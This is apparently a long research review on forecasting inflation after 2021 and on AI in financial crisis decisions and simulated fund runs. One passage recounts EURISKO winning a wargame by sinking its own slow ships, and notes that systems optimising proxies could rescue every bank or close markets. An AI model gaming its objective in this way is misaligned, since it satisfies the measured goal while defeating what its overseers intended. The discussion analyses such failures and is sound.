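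Kernel weighting, the version that used the data to choose the months, was less reliable. It forecast 2.21% for core CPI, almost the same as the unadjusted model, and 3.19% for PCE inflation, when the actual rate was 5.96%.

None of the adjustments indicates when a surge will end. The model fitted to 1973–1980 forecasts inflation of about 8.3% indefinitely, and the kernel-weighted model's forecast rises toward about 14%. By the second half of 2023, US inflation was back between 3% and 4%. A forecaster who had correctly switched to 1970s data in December 2020 would have needed to switch back about two years later, using other evidence to decide when.

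### Choosing the 1970s without hindsight

Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s at the time. He points to rising oil prices, low interest rates, heavy government spending and very high supply chain pressure, as measured by a Federal Reserve Bank of New York index. But the New York Fed first published that index in January 2022. A forecaster in December 2020 could have read about delayed shipments and scarce computer chips, but could not have used the index to compare supply chain pressure with earlier decades.

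He also reports that he used the 1970s in this way in May 2021, and that his forecasts were far above any others available. This is some evidence that the idea did not come from hindsight, but it is weaker evidence for the December forecasts, because by mid-May official figures showed that prices had risen 4.2% in a year.

The results also depend on details that nobody could have settled in advance. Stevanović tried 56 windows in the 1970s and early 1980s, and 34 of them gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. Forecasts from the intercept correction vary much more with the reference period. Periods starting between September 1977 and April 1979 gave 6% to 8%, but those starting in 1974 and 1975 gave negative forecasts, because inflation fell in the recession that followed the first oil shock. The forecasts also differed by software, as the window from 1973 to 1980 gave 6.19% in one program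 and 7.69% in another.

He also tested the approach by forecasting inflation for 1979, using the first oil shock as the precedent. Inflation averaged 12.45% that year. The ordinary model forecast 8.00%, the intercept correction 12.92% and the similarity approach 9.08%. Kernel weighting gave 7.71%, worse than the ordinary model, because oil prices were not rising fast at the end of 1978.

Inflation surged in both of Stevanović's test years, 1979 and 2021, so they can't be used to measure how often the method gives a false alarm. 2008 would be a good test. That July, US prices were 5.6% higher than a year earlier, and oil had risen by about 80%. Forecasts from a model fitted to 1973–1980 move toward 8.3% from any starting point, so the model would have predicted roughly that rate for the coming year. By July 2009, prices had fallen by 2.1%. Stevanović rules out 2008 as a precedent for 2021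 because demand collapsed, but few people knew in July 2008 that a collapse was coming.

A forecaster might have avoided that mistake by requiring disrupted supply chains as well as expensive oil. This requirement would have helped less in 2011, when oil was above $100 a barrel, interest rates were near zero, the Federal Reserve was buying bonds, and the earthquake in Japan had interrupted the supply of car parts. Inflation reached 3.9% that September and fell to 2.0% a year later.

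Suppose that conditions like these lead to 7% inflation one time in three and to 2% otherwise. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is then

(1/3) × 7% + (2/3) × 2% ≈ 3.7%,

which is close to what the ordinary ARMA model forecast for 2021. It would look like a failure whenever a surge came, and it would still be the best single number. A forecaster who reported a one-in-three chance of 7% would give a central bank far more useful information than one who reported 3.7%. The studies in this section mostly score single numbers, so they can't distinguish a forecaster who saw no danger of a surge from one who thought it possible but unlikely.

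### Two language models in three roles

Older Americans expected higher inflation in 2021 than younger ones did. In a New York Fed survey that Stevanović cites, the median February forecast for the coming year was 4.0% among people over 60 and 3.0% among people under 40. He attributes the gap to older people's experience of the 1970s. To test whether experience affects professional forecasts too, he gave large language models different career histories.

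Stevanović tested Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o in three versions: a senior economist who remembered the 1973 oil embargo and the high inflation that followed, a junior economist whose career began in the mid-2000s, and a neutral version with no career history. All three received the same economic data and the same instruction to forecast each month of 2021. Stevanović repeated this with the data available in January, April, July and October 2021, running each combination of model, version and date five times, which produced 120 sets of forecasts.

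| Data available in | Senior role | Junior role | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 |
| April 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 |
| October 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 |

The obvious objection is look-ahead leakage, since both models had trained on text written after 2021. Stevanović deals with it by assuming that the leakage is the same in every role. If it adds λ to both forecasts, the gap between them is

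(senior + λ) − (junior + λ) = senior − junior,

and λ disappears. The assumption allows the leakage to be large, but it permits conclusions only about the gap. The senior role's forecast of 6.58% in July was close to the outcome, but that is no evidence of forecasting skill, because λ is still in it.

The leakage may also differ between the roles. The senior role's instructions mention the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, and many articles written after 2021 discuss both alongside the recent surge. Suppose that without leakage the forecasts would be 3.0% in the senior role and 2.4% in the other, and that leakage triggered by these words adds 0.9 points in the senior role only. The gap would then be 1.5 points, although the role itself accounts for only 0.6.

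Stevanović answers that leakage of this kind would not easily explain why the gap narrowed as the year went on. However, most of the narrowing comes from how he calculates the average. By October the models already had the actual figures for January to September, which were identical in every role, and only three months were left to forecast. For those months the forecasts were 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2% in the senior role and 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5% in the junior role. The average gap was 1.5 points, about the same as in January. It had widened to about 2.3 points in April, when nine months were left to forecast.

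The instructions may explain most of the result. In them, the junior economist's view of inflation was anchored to the low and stable rates of the past two decades. A model that follows this instruction will forecast low inflation, whether or not experience has that effect on real economists. The neutral version's forecasts always fell between those of the other two versions, as one would expect if each description pushed the forecast in its own direction. The experiment is good evidence that the description of a role can move a language model's forecast by a percentage point or two, which matters to banks that use such forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about how people learn from inflation.

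### Where machine learning did better

Some machine-learning models detected the surge. One was Philippe Goulet Coulombe's neural network version of the Phillips curve. Separate parts of the network estimate quantities that economists already use, such as expected inflation and the gap between demand and what the economy can produce. The forecast combines these estimates, so a user can see which of them is pushing it up.

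He estimated one version on data up to the end of 2019 and then followed it through the pandemic. Its measure of excess demand was well above zero for most of 2021, while the measures that conventional models used were negative, mainly because the network relied more on job vacancies and hours worked than on unemployment. In 2021 unemployment was still above its pre-pandemic level, which suggested spare capacity, but employers had far more vacancies than usual.

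After the slump of 2020, the network forecast much too little inflation because it treated the lockdowns as an ordinary recession. For the second quarter of 2022, two versions of it forecast inflation of 6% and 6.7%, but prices rose at an annual rate of roughly 10%. Goulet Coulombe recommends combining the network with expert judgment, especially in highly unusual times.

This result may not contradict the view that the mix of years mattered more than the model, because the two tests were different. The network forecast short periods ahead with data that kept arriving during 2021, while Stevanović's models had to forecast a whole year from December 2020. His machine-learning models also had a measure of vacancies among their inputs, so having that data was not enough. The network's structure may have helped by directing it towards measures of demand. Goulet Coulombe, who published the model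 in 2022, may also have kept its design partly because it worked on 2021. Estimating the model on data up to 2019 does not rule this out.

British evidence suggests that detailed price data become useful when shocks are large. In a preliminary paper, *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with the individual shop prices that officials collect to calculate UK inflation. For each category of goods, they measured the share of prices that had not changed and the distribution of changes in the rest, then trained boosted trees on these figures. The trees did worse than a simple model using only past inflation at every horizon before 2020, but better at nearly every horizon afterwards.

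Nobody knew when the change would come, so Chen and colleagues combined three forecasts, based on shop prices, general economic data and past inflation. After each outcome, their method shifts weight towards the forecasts that have recently done well, much like the weighting rule described earlier for crisis models. It then divides a small part of the total weight equally among the three, so if that part is 3%, each forecast always keeps at least 1%. Without this minimum, the shop-price forecast could have lost almost all its weight during the long calm and taken years to regain it.

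The combination did about as well as the simple model before 2020 and better at all 24 monthly horizons afterwards. But it can only adjust to errors that have already happened. The weight on the shop-price forecast was highest in 2023, after UK inflation had peaked at 11.1% in October 2022.

In the Netherlands, where inflation reached 17.1% in September 2022, Berben and colleagues compared 61 forecasting models over 2010–2023. The best overall was ridge regression, a linear regression that chooses its weights β to minimise

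sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights.

The second term stops the regression from putting large weights on chance patterns, so many inputs each have a small effect on the forecast. Because the formula is linear, the regression's forecasts have no upper limit. The random forest helped little in either calm or volatile years.

Ridge regression was the worst machine-learning model when Berben and colleagues used it to forecast the yearly inflation rate directly, but the best when they used it to forecast each month's price change and compounded the results. Compounding also loosens a limit on random forests, which cannot forecast a value above the highest in their training data. If the largest monthly rise in that data is 1%, a forest can forecast a yearly rate of up to 12.7%, even if no training year came near that figure.

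Ridge regression did best on services and on core inflation. For headline inflation, which includes food and energy, no model consistently beat a simple benchmark over the whole period. The models also did not consistently beat the Dutch central bank's own forecasts, which were often significantly better one and two months ahead. The bank's staff could account for energy taxes and levies that the government had already announced, which were not among the models' inputs. The one exception was industrial goods other than energy, where ridge regression clearly beat the bank's forecasts during the surge.

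The choice of model also mattered more. With the pandemic and the surge included, the spread in accuracy between models was on average 3.3 times as wide as in the years before. A bank that chose its model based on performance in 2010–2019 would have had little evidence to tell good models from bad ones, and the differences became large only during the pandemic and the surge, when it most needed the forecasts.

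Beck and Wolf's hedged forest replaces the random forest's plain average of its trees' forecasts with a weighted one. It gives more weight to trees with smaller recent errors and allows negative weights, so that trees with similar errors can offset each other. Negative weights also let the combined forecast exceed the highest forecast from any single tree, which a plain average cannot do. For example, if two trees forecast 4% and 3% and have weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the combined forecast is 4.5%.

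Over 1990–2023, the hedged forest's typical error was 2.8% to 7.0% lower than the ordinary forest's, depending on the price index, which is a consistent but small gain. For US inflation 12 months ahead, it reduced the typical error from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.8. An improvement of this size would not have raised a forecast of 3% to 7%. Beck and Wolf report that the largest gains came after recessions, but they give no separate figure for the surge.

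### Inflation in 2026

The energy shock of 2026 is a natural test of models trained on data from 2021 and 2022, but there is very little evidence so far. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) uses US data up to mid-2026. Its main results pool about 200 forecasts at each horizon, only a handful of them for 2026.

One study compared four traditional models with four machine-learning models, using only data published by the time of each forecast. At three months ahead, the random walk was still hard to beat, and any advantage of machine learning over the Phillips curve was too small to distinguish from chance. Gradient-boosted trees were the only method that consistently did well at six and 12 months.

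Agyekum and Obese also report that a random forest relied heavily on PCE inflation when they trained it on revised data and hardly at all when they trained it on the original figures. Their dataset probably contains an error. It shows revisions of up to 15 points to yearly GDP growth and 11 points to PCE inflation, far larger than the real ones, probably because the original series mixes index values with different base years. If so, the forest should have given the original PCE figures little weight, and the finding is weak evidence about the effect of revisions and little reason to doubt studies that use revised data.

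For language models, 2026 could provide a cleaner test than 2021. If a model's training ended in 2025, its training data can't include reports of 2026 inflation, so researchers would not need to assume that leakage cancels out. The test would need forecasts for the whole year, because a model that had simply learned to predict surges would score well if tested only on the months when prices jumped.

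### Forecast errors and policy errors

Forecast error, the gap between the forecast and the outcome, is different from policy error, the harm done by choosing a worse action than the best one available at the time. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts in 2021 were clearly too low, but how much harm they did is less certain.

Stevanović cites an estimate by the economists Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri that the Federal Reserve's loose policy added roughly 3 percentage points to peak inflation. He calculates that removing the demand shocks of the last three quarters of 2021 lowers the peak by about 2.5 points. Neither figure measures how much a better forecast would have helped. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so even a perfect forecast in December 2020 could not have prevented most of the inflation of 2021.

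A higher forecast would not necessarily have changed the decision either. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve had decided to let inflation run moderately above 2% for a time to make up for earlier years below it. The FOMC expected 2021 inflation of 4.2% by September of that year and 5.3% by December, but it did not raise interest rates until March 2022. Its forecast for 2022 was probably more important. In December 2021 the committee still expected inflation to fall to 2.6% the following year. The serious error was underestimating how long the surge would last, and a model that was accurate only for 2021 would not have corrected it.

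The right decision also depends on how much harm each choice could do, which an inflation model does not estimate. Suppose that raising interest rates early does harm of 1 if no surge comes and prevents harm of 4 if one does. Raising them is then worthwhile if the chance of a surge is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With the one-in-three chance from the earlier example, the central bank should act, although the most likely outcome is still inflation of 2%. With the same forecast, it should wait if early action would prevent harm of only 1.

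## Crisis decisions whose goals and options are not known in advance

A central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates knows its options and roughly what it wants to achieve. In a severe financial crisis, the authorities may have to invent the measure they use, and may agree on their goals only while choosing it. Learned decision systems normally need someone to specify the goals and options beforehand.

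### The standard decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions pay off. The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state s describes the current situation. The action space A is the set of actions the system can choose from. The transition probability P(s′|s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) is a number for how good or bad the immediate result is. The value of an action is then

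Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The system picks the action with the highest Q.

Suppose a bank is in trouble and its collapse would do £50 billion of damage. If the central bank refuses to lend, the chance of collapse is 40%. Lending costs £5 billion and reduces the chance to 10%. If there are no later decisions and no discounting, lending is worth −(5 + 0.1 × 50) = −10 and refusing is worth −(0.4 × 50) = −20, in billions of pounds, so the system lends.

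In a crisis, any of these parts may be missing. The central bank may not know part of the state, such as who would lose money if the bank failed. The 10% comes from earlier loans, and this one might frighten other lenders instead of calming them. The best measure may be something other than lending or refusing to lend. The £50 billion adds together losses to different people, and somebody has to decide how to count those losses.

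More data can improve estimates of how likely each outcome is and the description of the current state, but it can't determine how much each loss should matter. This is why Daníelsson and colleagues doubt that anyone could give AI a goal such as "keep the financial system stable". They think AI works best when its objectives are known and its possible actions are limited.

### One rescue scored in two ways

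Suppose the authorities can either rescue a large bank by guaranteeing its debts or close it and let its creditors take the losses. Everyone accepts these estimates, in billions of pounds:

| | Rescue | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to taxpayers | 20 | 2 |
| Lost output | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of extra risk-taking in later years | 30 | 5 |

The last row is there because bankers who expect a rescue may take more risks. If that row has weight w and the others have weight 1, rescue has the lower loss when w is below 0.88, and closure does when w is above it. For example, the losses are 45 for rescue and 54.5 for closure at w = 0.5, and 60 and 57 at w = 1.

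Two ministers could agree on every forecast in the table and still disagree about the rescue. One might give later risk-taking a low weight because the damage is distant and better rules could still prevent it. The goal of keeping the financial system stable does not settle the disagreement, because both ministers share it. The table also doesn't show who bears the losses. Daníelsson and colleagues ask how a machine should weigh losses that fall on richer and poorer people.

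A measurable substitute would be easier to optimise but could have perverse results. A system told to minimise bank failures could rescue every bank, and one told to minimise price swings could keep the markets closed. Daníelsson and colleagues give the example of EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat entered in a fleet wargame in the 1980s. It sank its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre better. The rules allowed this and EURISKO won, but no human admiral would do it routinely.

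In *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, Danielsson argues that the practical goals in the worst crises are unknown beforehand, because if we knew them we would have the right laws in place and the crisis probably wouldn't have happened. This goes too far, because authorities can know what they want but lack the votes for it. The claim that nobody foresees the crises that happen goes too far for much the same reason. A more convincing view of the goals is that their relative weights are in dispute until a particular crisis shows who would pay.

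Authorities may also keep their goals vague on purpose. Central banks often avoid promising a rescue so that banks don't count on one, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that a machine with fixed objectives can't keep its goals vague, since others can infer them from its actions. However, Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, proposes that central banks give up some of this ambiguity by committing in advance to support markets at set trigger points. If trading programs can predict that the central bank will step in after a certain fall in prices, they gain nothing by coordinating on strategies that pay off only if prices fall further. He acknowledges that badly designed triggers would invite abuse.

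Another possible answer is to leave the machine uncertain about the goal, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. Suppose it assigns equal probability to w = 0.5 and w = 1. The expected loss is 52.5 for the rescue and 55.75 for closure, so it would choose the rescue if it had to act without asking. If it could first ask a person for the value of w, it would choose the rescue for w = 0.5 and closure for w = 1, for an expected loss of 51. Asking is therefore worth £1.5 billion, so a well-designed system would ask unless the delay cost more than that. This is better than a fixed goal, but a person still has to choose w. A machine could instead try to infer w from past rescues, but there are few of them, and the governments that carried them out had different priorities.

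### Measures that were not on the list

Three rescues show how the list of possible actions can change during a crisis.

In September 1992, with several large Swedish banks close to failure, the government promised that the banks would meet their commitments to creditors, and parliament passed the necessary law that December. The state also took full ownership of one of the banks, Nordbanken, and moved its worst loans to a new company, Securum, which could take years to sell them. The finance ministry led the rescue, although Danielsson and Uthemann credit Sweden's central bank with creating this division into a good bank and a bad bank. The idea was not new, since Mellon Bank in Pittsburgh had split off its bad loans in 1988, but Sweden had no recent experience of using it for a failing state-owned bank while guaranteeing the debts of the whole banking system.

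On 23 March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Its ordinary powers did not allow this, so it used an emergency lending power that requires the Treasury's approval. It lent to a company created to buy the bonds, and the Treasury put up money to absorb the first losses. Companies' borrowing costs began to fall soon after the announcement, but the purchases did not start until 12 May. They peaked at about $14 billion, out of a possible $750 billion. Most of the effect seems to have come from the announcement, so a model that had learned how much bond prices rise for each dollar spent would have badly mispredicted the effect.

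Whether the Federal Reserve's March 2020 promise to buy corporate bonds counts as an unknown option depends on the dataset. The Bank of England had bought corporate bonds in 2009 and the European Central Bank had been buying them since 2016, so a model trained on data from several countries would have had related examples. But it would still have had to predict whether such a promise would work in the United States during the March 2020 panic.

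In March 2023, the Swiss government used emergency constitutional powers to arrange the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS. Its emergency ordinance allowed the merger without a shareholder vote and let the central bank lend against a government guarantee. The financial regulator also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. The government acted by ordinance, although Danielsson writes that an emergency session of parliament changed the law. Parliament met only in April, when its lower house voted against financial commitments that were already binding.

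In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the bonds, and the regulator appealed. The legality of one of the rescue's main measures was therefore still in dispute more than two years later. If a program had been choosing from a list of lawful actions in March 2023, someone would have had to decide whether the list should include wiping out the bonds.

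### Why past data cannot value an untried measure

Researchers often want to know how a new policy would have done in past cases in which people followed a different one. The standard method is importance weighting:

V(π) = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here n is the number of past cases, rᵢ is the result of case i, μ(a|s) is the probability that the authorities at the time took action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take it. Actions get more weight if the new policy is more likely to take them than the authorities were.

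For example, suppose that in 100 similar cases the authorities lent to the troubled bank 80 times and closed it 20 times. The average loss was 10 after lending and 20 after closure. The new policy would do each half the time. Every lending case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every closure a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated loss is

(80 × 0.625 × 10 + 20 × 2.5 × 20) / 100 = 15,

which is right, since half of 10 plus half of 20 is 15. (It is right only if the two groups of banks were alike. If the authorities mainly closed the weakest banks, closure will look worse than it is.)

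Now suppose the new policy would lend half the time and otherwise guarantee all the bank's debts, which nobody has tried. The formula gives an estimated loss of (80 × 0.625 × 10) / 100 = 5, half the estimate for always lending. The estimate is lower only because the data include no guarantees, so the total leaves out any losses they would cause. For the same reason, a policy of always giving the guarantee would get an estimated loss of 0.

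The formula is valid only if μ(a|s) is above zero wherever π(a|s) is. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It gives 10 for the mixed policy, which amounts to assuming that the guarantee works exactly as well as lending. It gives 0/0 for the policy of always giving the guarantee. Even a single trial helps little, because a measure that the authorities had a 1% chance of choosing gets a weight of 100, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on that one case.

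Daníelsson and colleagues likewise argue that a system relying on past patterns can't estimate an action's effect in a given state if there are no data on what the action does in that state. They conclude that the system would need a causal model based on economic theory. A researcher could also describe each measure by features such as its size, the assets involved and who bears the losses, and assume that measures with similar features have similar effects. This could give a useful estimate for the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, but it would depend on which features the researcher chose.

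### Interest-rate rules found by reinforcement learning

Setting interest rates is much closer to the ideal problem, because there is one main action, a long record of its use and a fairly clear mandate. The usual benchmark is the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993. With inflation π and output y per cent above its normal level, it sets the interest rate at

1 + 1.5π + 0.5y,

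so with inflation at 2% and normal output the rate is 4%.

Hinterlang and Tänzer (*Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, 2021) and Wang, Feinstein and Chen (*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, 2025) used American data to look for better rules for setting interest rates. Both teams fitted a model of the economy to the data, then trained a program to set rates in that model.

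| | Hinterlang and Tänzer | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mid-1987 to mid-2007 | 1955 to 2025 |
| Main loss each quarter | 0.5(π − 2)² + 0.5y² | (π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)² |
| Permitted actions | Any interest rate from zero up | Mainly −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points a quarter |
| High inflation in the data | No, the peak was 4.2% | Yes, the 1970s and 2022 |
| 2008 crisis in the data | No | Yes |

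In the second loss formula, u is the unemployment rate and Δi is the change in the interest rate.

In an economy modeled with neural networks, Hinterlang and Tänzer's best rule had an average loss of 1.04 over the 20 years, 45.5% lower than the 1.91 implied by what actually happened. In a linear model of the same economy, their best rule had a loss of 1.80, only about 6% lower than 1.91. The Taylor rule had a loss of 7.36 in the neural network model and 1.96 in the linear one. Most of the apparent advantage over the Federal Reserve therefore depends on which model is closer to the real economy.

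The neural economy fits the data better, but oddly, higher interest rates raise inflation in it when output is below normal. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when inflation fell as the economy recovered, partly because computers became cheaper. A program trained in this economy learns to exploit the pattern whether or not it is real. The result is also in-sample, because the same 20 years of data were used to fit the economy and to score the rules.

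The best rule behaves oddly in conditions that the data hardly covered. When inflation is above 2% and output is above normal, it sets a lower interest rate than when output is normal. Hinterlang and Tänzer note that such combinations may never have occurred in training. In 2022, inflation by their measure passed 7%, far beyond anything in the sample. Another of their learned rules levels off at an interest rate of about 5.5% once inflation reaches about 4% in a strong economy. This rule is a neural network in which each unit's value is capped, so it can't keep raising the rate as inflation rises. By comparison, the Taylor rule would set a rate of 13% at 8% inflation and normal output.

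They also tested their simpler, linear rules in 11 other models of the economy, several of which include banks or housing markets. One of these rules reduced the combined swings in inflation and output by an average of 19% compared with the Taylor rule. But the linear rule that had done best in the neural economy did 11% worse than the Taylor rule. The nonlinear rules, including the best rule overall, were too complex for this test.

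Wang and colleagues' data contain both the 1970s and the 2008 crisis, but this helps less than it might because their model uses one set of linear equations for all 70 years. A rise in interest rates therefore has the same effect in 1975 as in 2021, and a crisis is only an unusually large random shock. In their main comparison, the best method was Q-learning with a table, which stores an estimate of Q for each action in each of 1,512 combinations of conditions. Its total loss averaged 615, compared with 683 for the Taylor rule and 715 for never changing the interest rate. Never changing the rate was only about 5% worse than the Taylor rule, so interest rates can't matter very much in this simulation.

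The permitted steps were also too small for real emergencies. The program could raise rates by at most half a point a quarter, or 2 points a year. The Federal Reserve raised rates by 4.25 points between March and December 2022, and cut them by 1.5 points within two weeks in March 2020. Wang and colleagues state that they trained and tested their programs in the same fitted model, so the results do not show how well the rules would perform during structural breaks or rare events. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes only that complex methods do not beat simple ones in small problems of this kind.

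Both programs could change only the interest rate, a more basic limit that allowing bigger steps would not fix. Hinterlang and Tänzer left out the years after mid-2007 because central banks had begun to buy assets on a large scale, and they describe their rules as suited to normal times. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero and still needed the bond programme.

Even the goal of interest-rate policy changes. In 2020 the Federal Reserve decided to tolerate inflation above 2% for a time, and it dropped that approach in August 2025. The loss formulas above treat inflation of 2.5% as being as bad as 1.5%, regardless of past inflation. A program trained on either formula would have needed a new loss function and retraining in 2020, and again in 2025.

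### Human crisis managers

People who run financial rescues also lack data and clear goals, so it may seem unfair to hold this against machines. Danielsson and Uthemann largely agree, writing that human regulators struggle with crises for the same reasons and that AI could help most in crises. They argue for keeping people in charge mainly on grounds of political legitimacy, reasoning by analogy and the power to revise goals.

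The argument from legitimacy is the strongest. A rescue moves large sums from some people to others, and may require the authorities to change the law or set it aside. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that courts and politicians tend to accept changing or suspending the law when it prevents the most effective solution. Danielsson argues that only political leaders have the mandate to do this. Even a perfect forecast of every option's results would not give anyone the right to choose w. The argument does not rule out using a machine to estimate the costs of rescue and closure for the people who do choose.

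In the 2019 version of their paper, Daníelsson and colleagues give the crisis of 1914 as an example of the authorities' ability to reason by analogy. As war approached, financial institutions across Europe rushed to call in loans. No one knew how the institutions were connected, but the authorities combined lessons from earlier bank failures with experience from other fields. In Britain, they let borrowers postpone payments and had the Treasury issue its own banknotes.

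These examples were chosen with hindsight, however, and experience can mislead. In September 2008, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the authorities had judged that investors had had time to prepare for the failure of Lehman Brothers, since its troubles had been known for months. A worldwide panic followed the failure. Daníelsson and colleagues call human regulators reasonably well equipped to respond to surprises but do not compare them with any alternative. Crises are still very costly, and nobody knows how much worse they would be without the people in charge.

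People can also change their goals during a crisis. Danielsson describes ministers, central bankers, judges and private firms working out what they want as they exchange information that nobody had written down. A program trained by reinforcement learning can't take part in this process because its goal is built into the reward it was trained on. A language model can in a limited sense, since a user can give it a new goal in a sentence, but someone still needs the legitimate authority to set that goal.

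### Older claims about what AI cannot do

Some of the claims about AI's abilities are out of date. The 2019 paper says that reinforcement learning does not get close to human performance at poker, which was already doubtful because the program Libratus had beaten professionals at two-player poker in 2017. The 2022 version drops the claim and cites a program that plays well against several opponents. Both versions also describe Diplomacy, a board game in which players must cooperate as well as compete, as particularly hard for AI. In late 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Both games have fixed rules and known winning conditions, so these results weaken the examples more than the argument about crises.

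The 2019 paper also claims that AI "is unable to reason about events it has not seen". This no longer holds as a general claim. In an example from Daníelsson's 2025 slides, the language model DeepSeek took 12 seconds to build its own model of how 25% American tariffs would affect Canada. It estimated that GDP would fall by 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%, compared with the 6% he attributes to the Bank of Canada. The example shows that a language model can produce a plausible analysis of a new policy, but not that the analysis was right, because most Canadian exports ended up exempt from the tariffs. The model may also have drawn on published estimates.

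Language models can also imitate the discussion among policymakers. In 2025, the economists Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair had them play the members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee at its July meeting. But the simulated members were setting an interest rate, a familiar action under an existing mandate. Simulated officials may also disagree mainly because the researchers described them differently, as in Stevanović's experiment with senior and junior economists.

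Simulations like these do not test the most important claim, that AI would handle an unprecedented crisis badly. A convincing test would need a crisis that began after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have learned its outcome during training.

The 2025 slides still describe AI as poor at intuition, which Daníelsson thinks crisis managers need to find useful parallels in unrelated fields. He offers no test of this, and language models readily suggest parallels. A model could well propose a state guarantee, a bad bank or a bond-buying programme that nobody had put on the list of options. That would partly solve the problem of unknown actions, but there would be no record of results from which to calculate the proposal's value. The authorities would also still have to find out whether it was legal and decide who should bear the losses.

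## Learning agents in simulated runs and sell-offs

No known financial crisis has involved large numbers of autonomous learning systems, so there is no record of how they behave in one. In such a crisis, outsiders would also struggle to tell funds that copied each other from funds that had received the same news. Researchers therefore build small artificial markets, let programs make the decisions, and change one condition at a time. These experiments can show how a particular kind of program reacts to particular rules, but not how often real markets would break down.

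### The redemption game

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors who hold one share each. Twenty of them never move. The other 30 choose whether to redeem (sell their share back to the fund now) or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay that, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

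2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 investors do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should stay if she expects fewer than 20 of the others to leave, so "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are both stable outcomes. Both remain stable for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range, each investor should leave whatever the others do, and above it, each should stay.

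A second version adds default risk by making θ the probability that the fund pays at all. At θ = 0.8, if nobody redeems, an investor who stays has an 80% chance of getting 2 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, instead of a certain 1.6. The average payoff is the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before.

### Investors that learn by trial and error

The first kind of investor used Q-learning with a table, as in the interest-rate simulation by Wang and colleagues, with one value for redeeming and one for staying at each level of θ. After each decision the program updates the value of the action it took:

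new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest payoff

The learning rate α was 0.1. The investors took the action with the higher value except during exploration, when they chose at random. The chance of exploration fell from near 100% at the start of training to below 1% by the end. Anand and colleagues ran the training 25 times, with 500,000 episodes each time.

Without default risk, all the investors redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. An investor would do the same if she expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. With default risk, they all redeemed up to a θ of about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do. At θ = 0.8, each of them ended up with 1, but they would have averaged 1.6 if all had stayed.

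In a shorter article on the study, Anand and colleagues write that all the Q-learning investors redeem even when fundamentals are strong. The working paper shows that this happens only when the fund can default or, to a lesser extent, when investors have inaccurate information about θ.

### The hot stove effect

The cause is a learning trap that Denrell and March named the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Take an agent that can stay in a market or leave it. Staying pays 1 with probability 98% and −20 with probability 2%, so on average it pays

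0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.58.

Leaving always pays 0, so the agent should stay. After a long run of good results it values staying at 1.0. Then the first loss arrives, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value becomes

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.

A purely greedy agent, which always takes the action with the higher value, now leaves. The value of staying changes only when the agent stays, so it remains at −1.1 permanently. About half of such agents leave within 35 rounds, and 87% within 100.

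Suppose instead that the agent still tries staying in 5% of the rounds in which it would otherwise leave. Each successful try moves the value a tenth of the way towards 1, so eight raise it from −1.1 to about 0.1, and the agent returns to the market. Those eight tries take about 160 rounds, and the next loss comes after an average of 50 rounds of staying. The agent therefore keeps returning but is in the market only about a quarter of the time.

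Slower learning helps with this. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first loss lowers the agent's estimate only from 1.0 to 0.79, and the agent stays. If it gave all its past results equal weight and never stopped exploring, its estimate would approach the true value of 0.58. Without exploration, an agent that weights results equally still leaves for good if its first loss comes within its first 20 rounds, because its average turns negative. This happens to about one agent in three.

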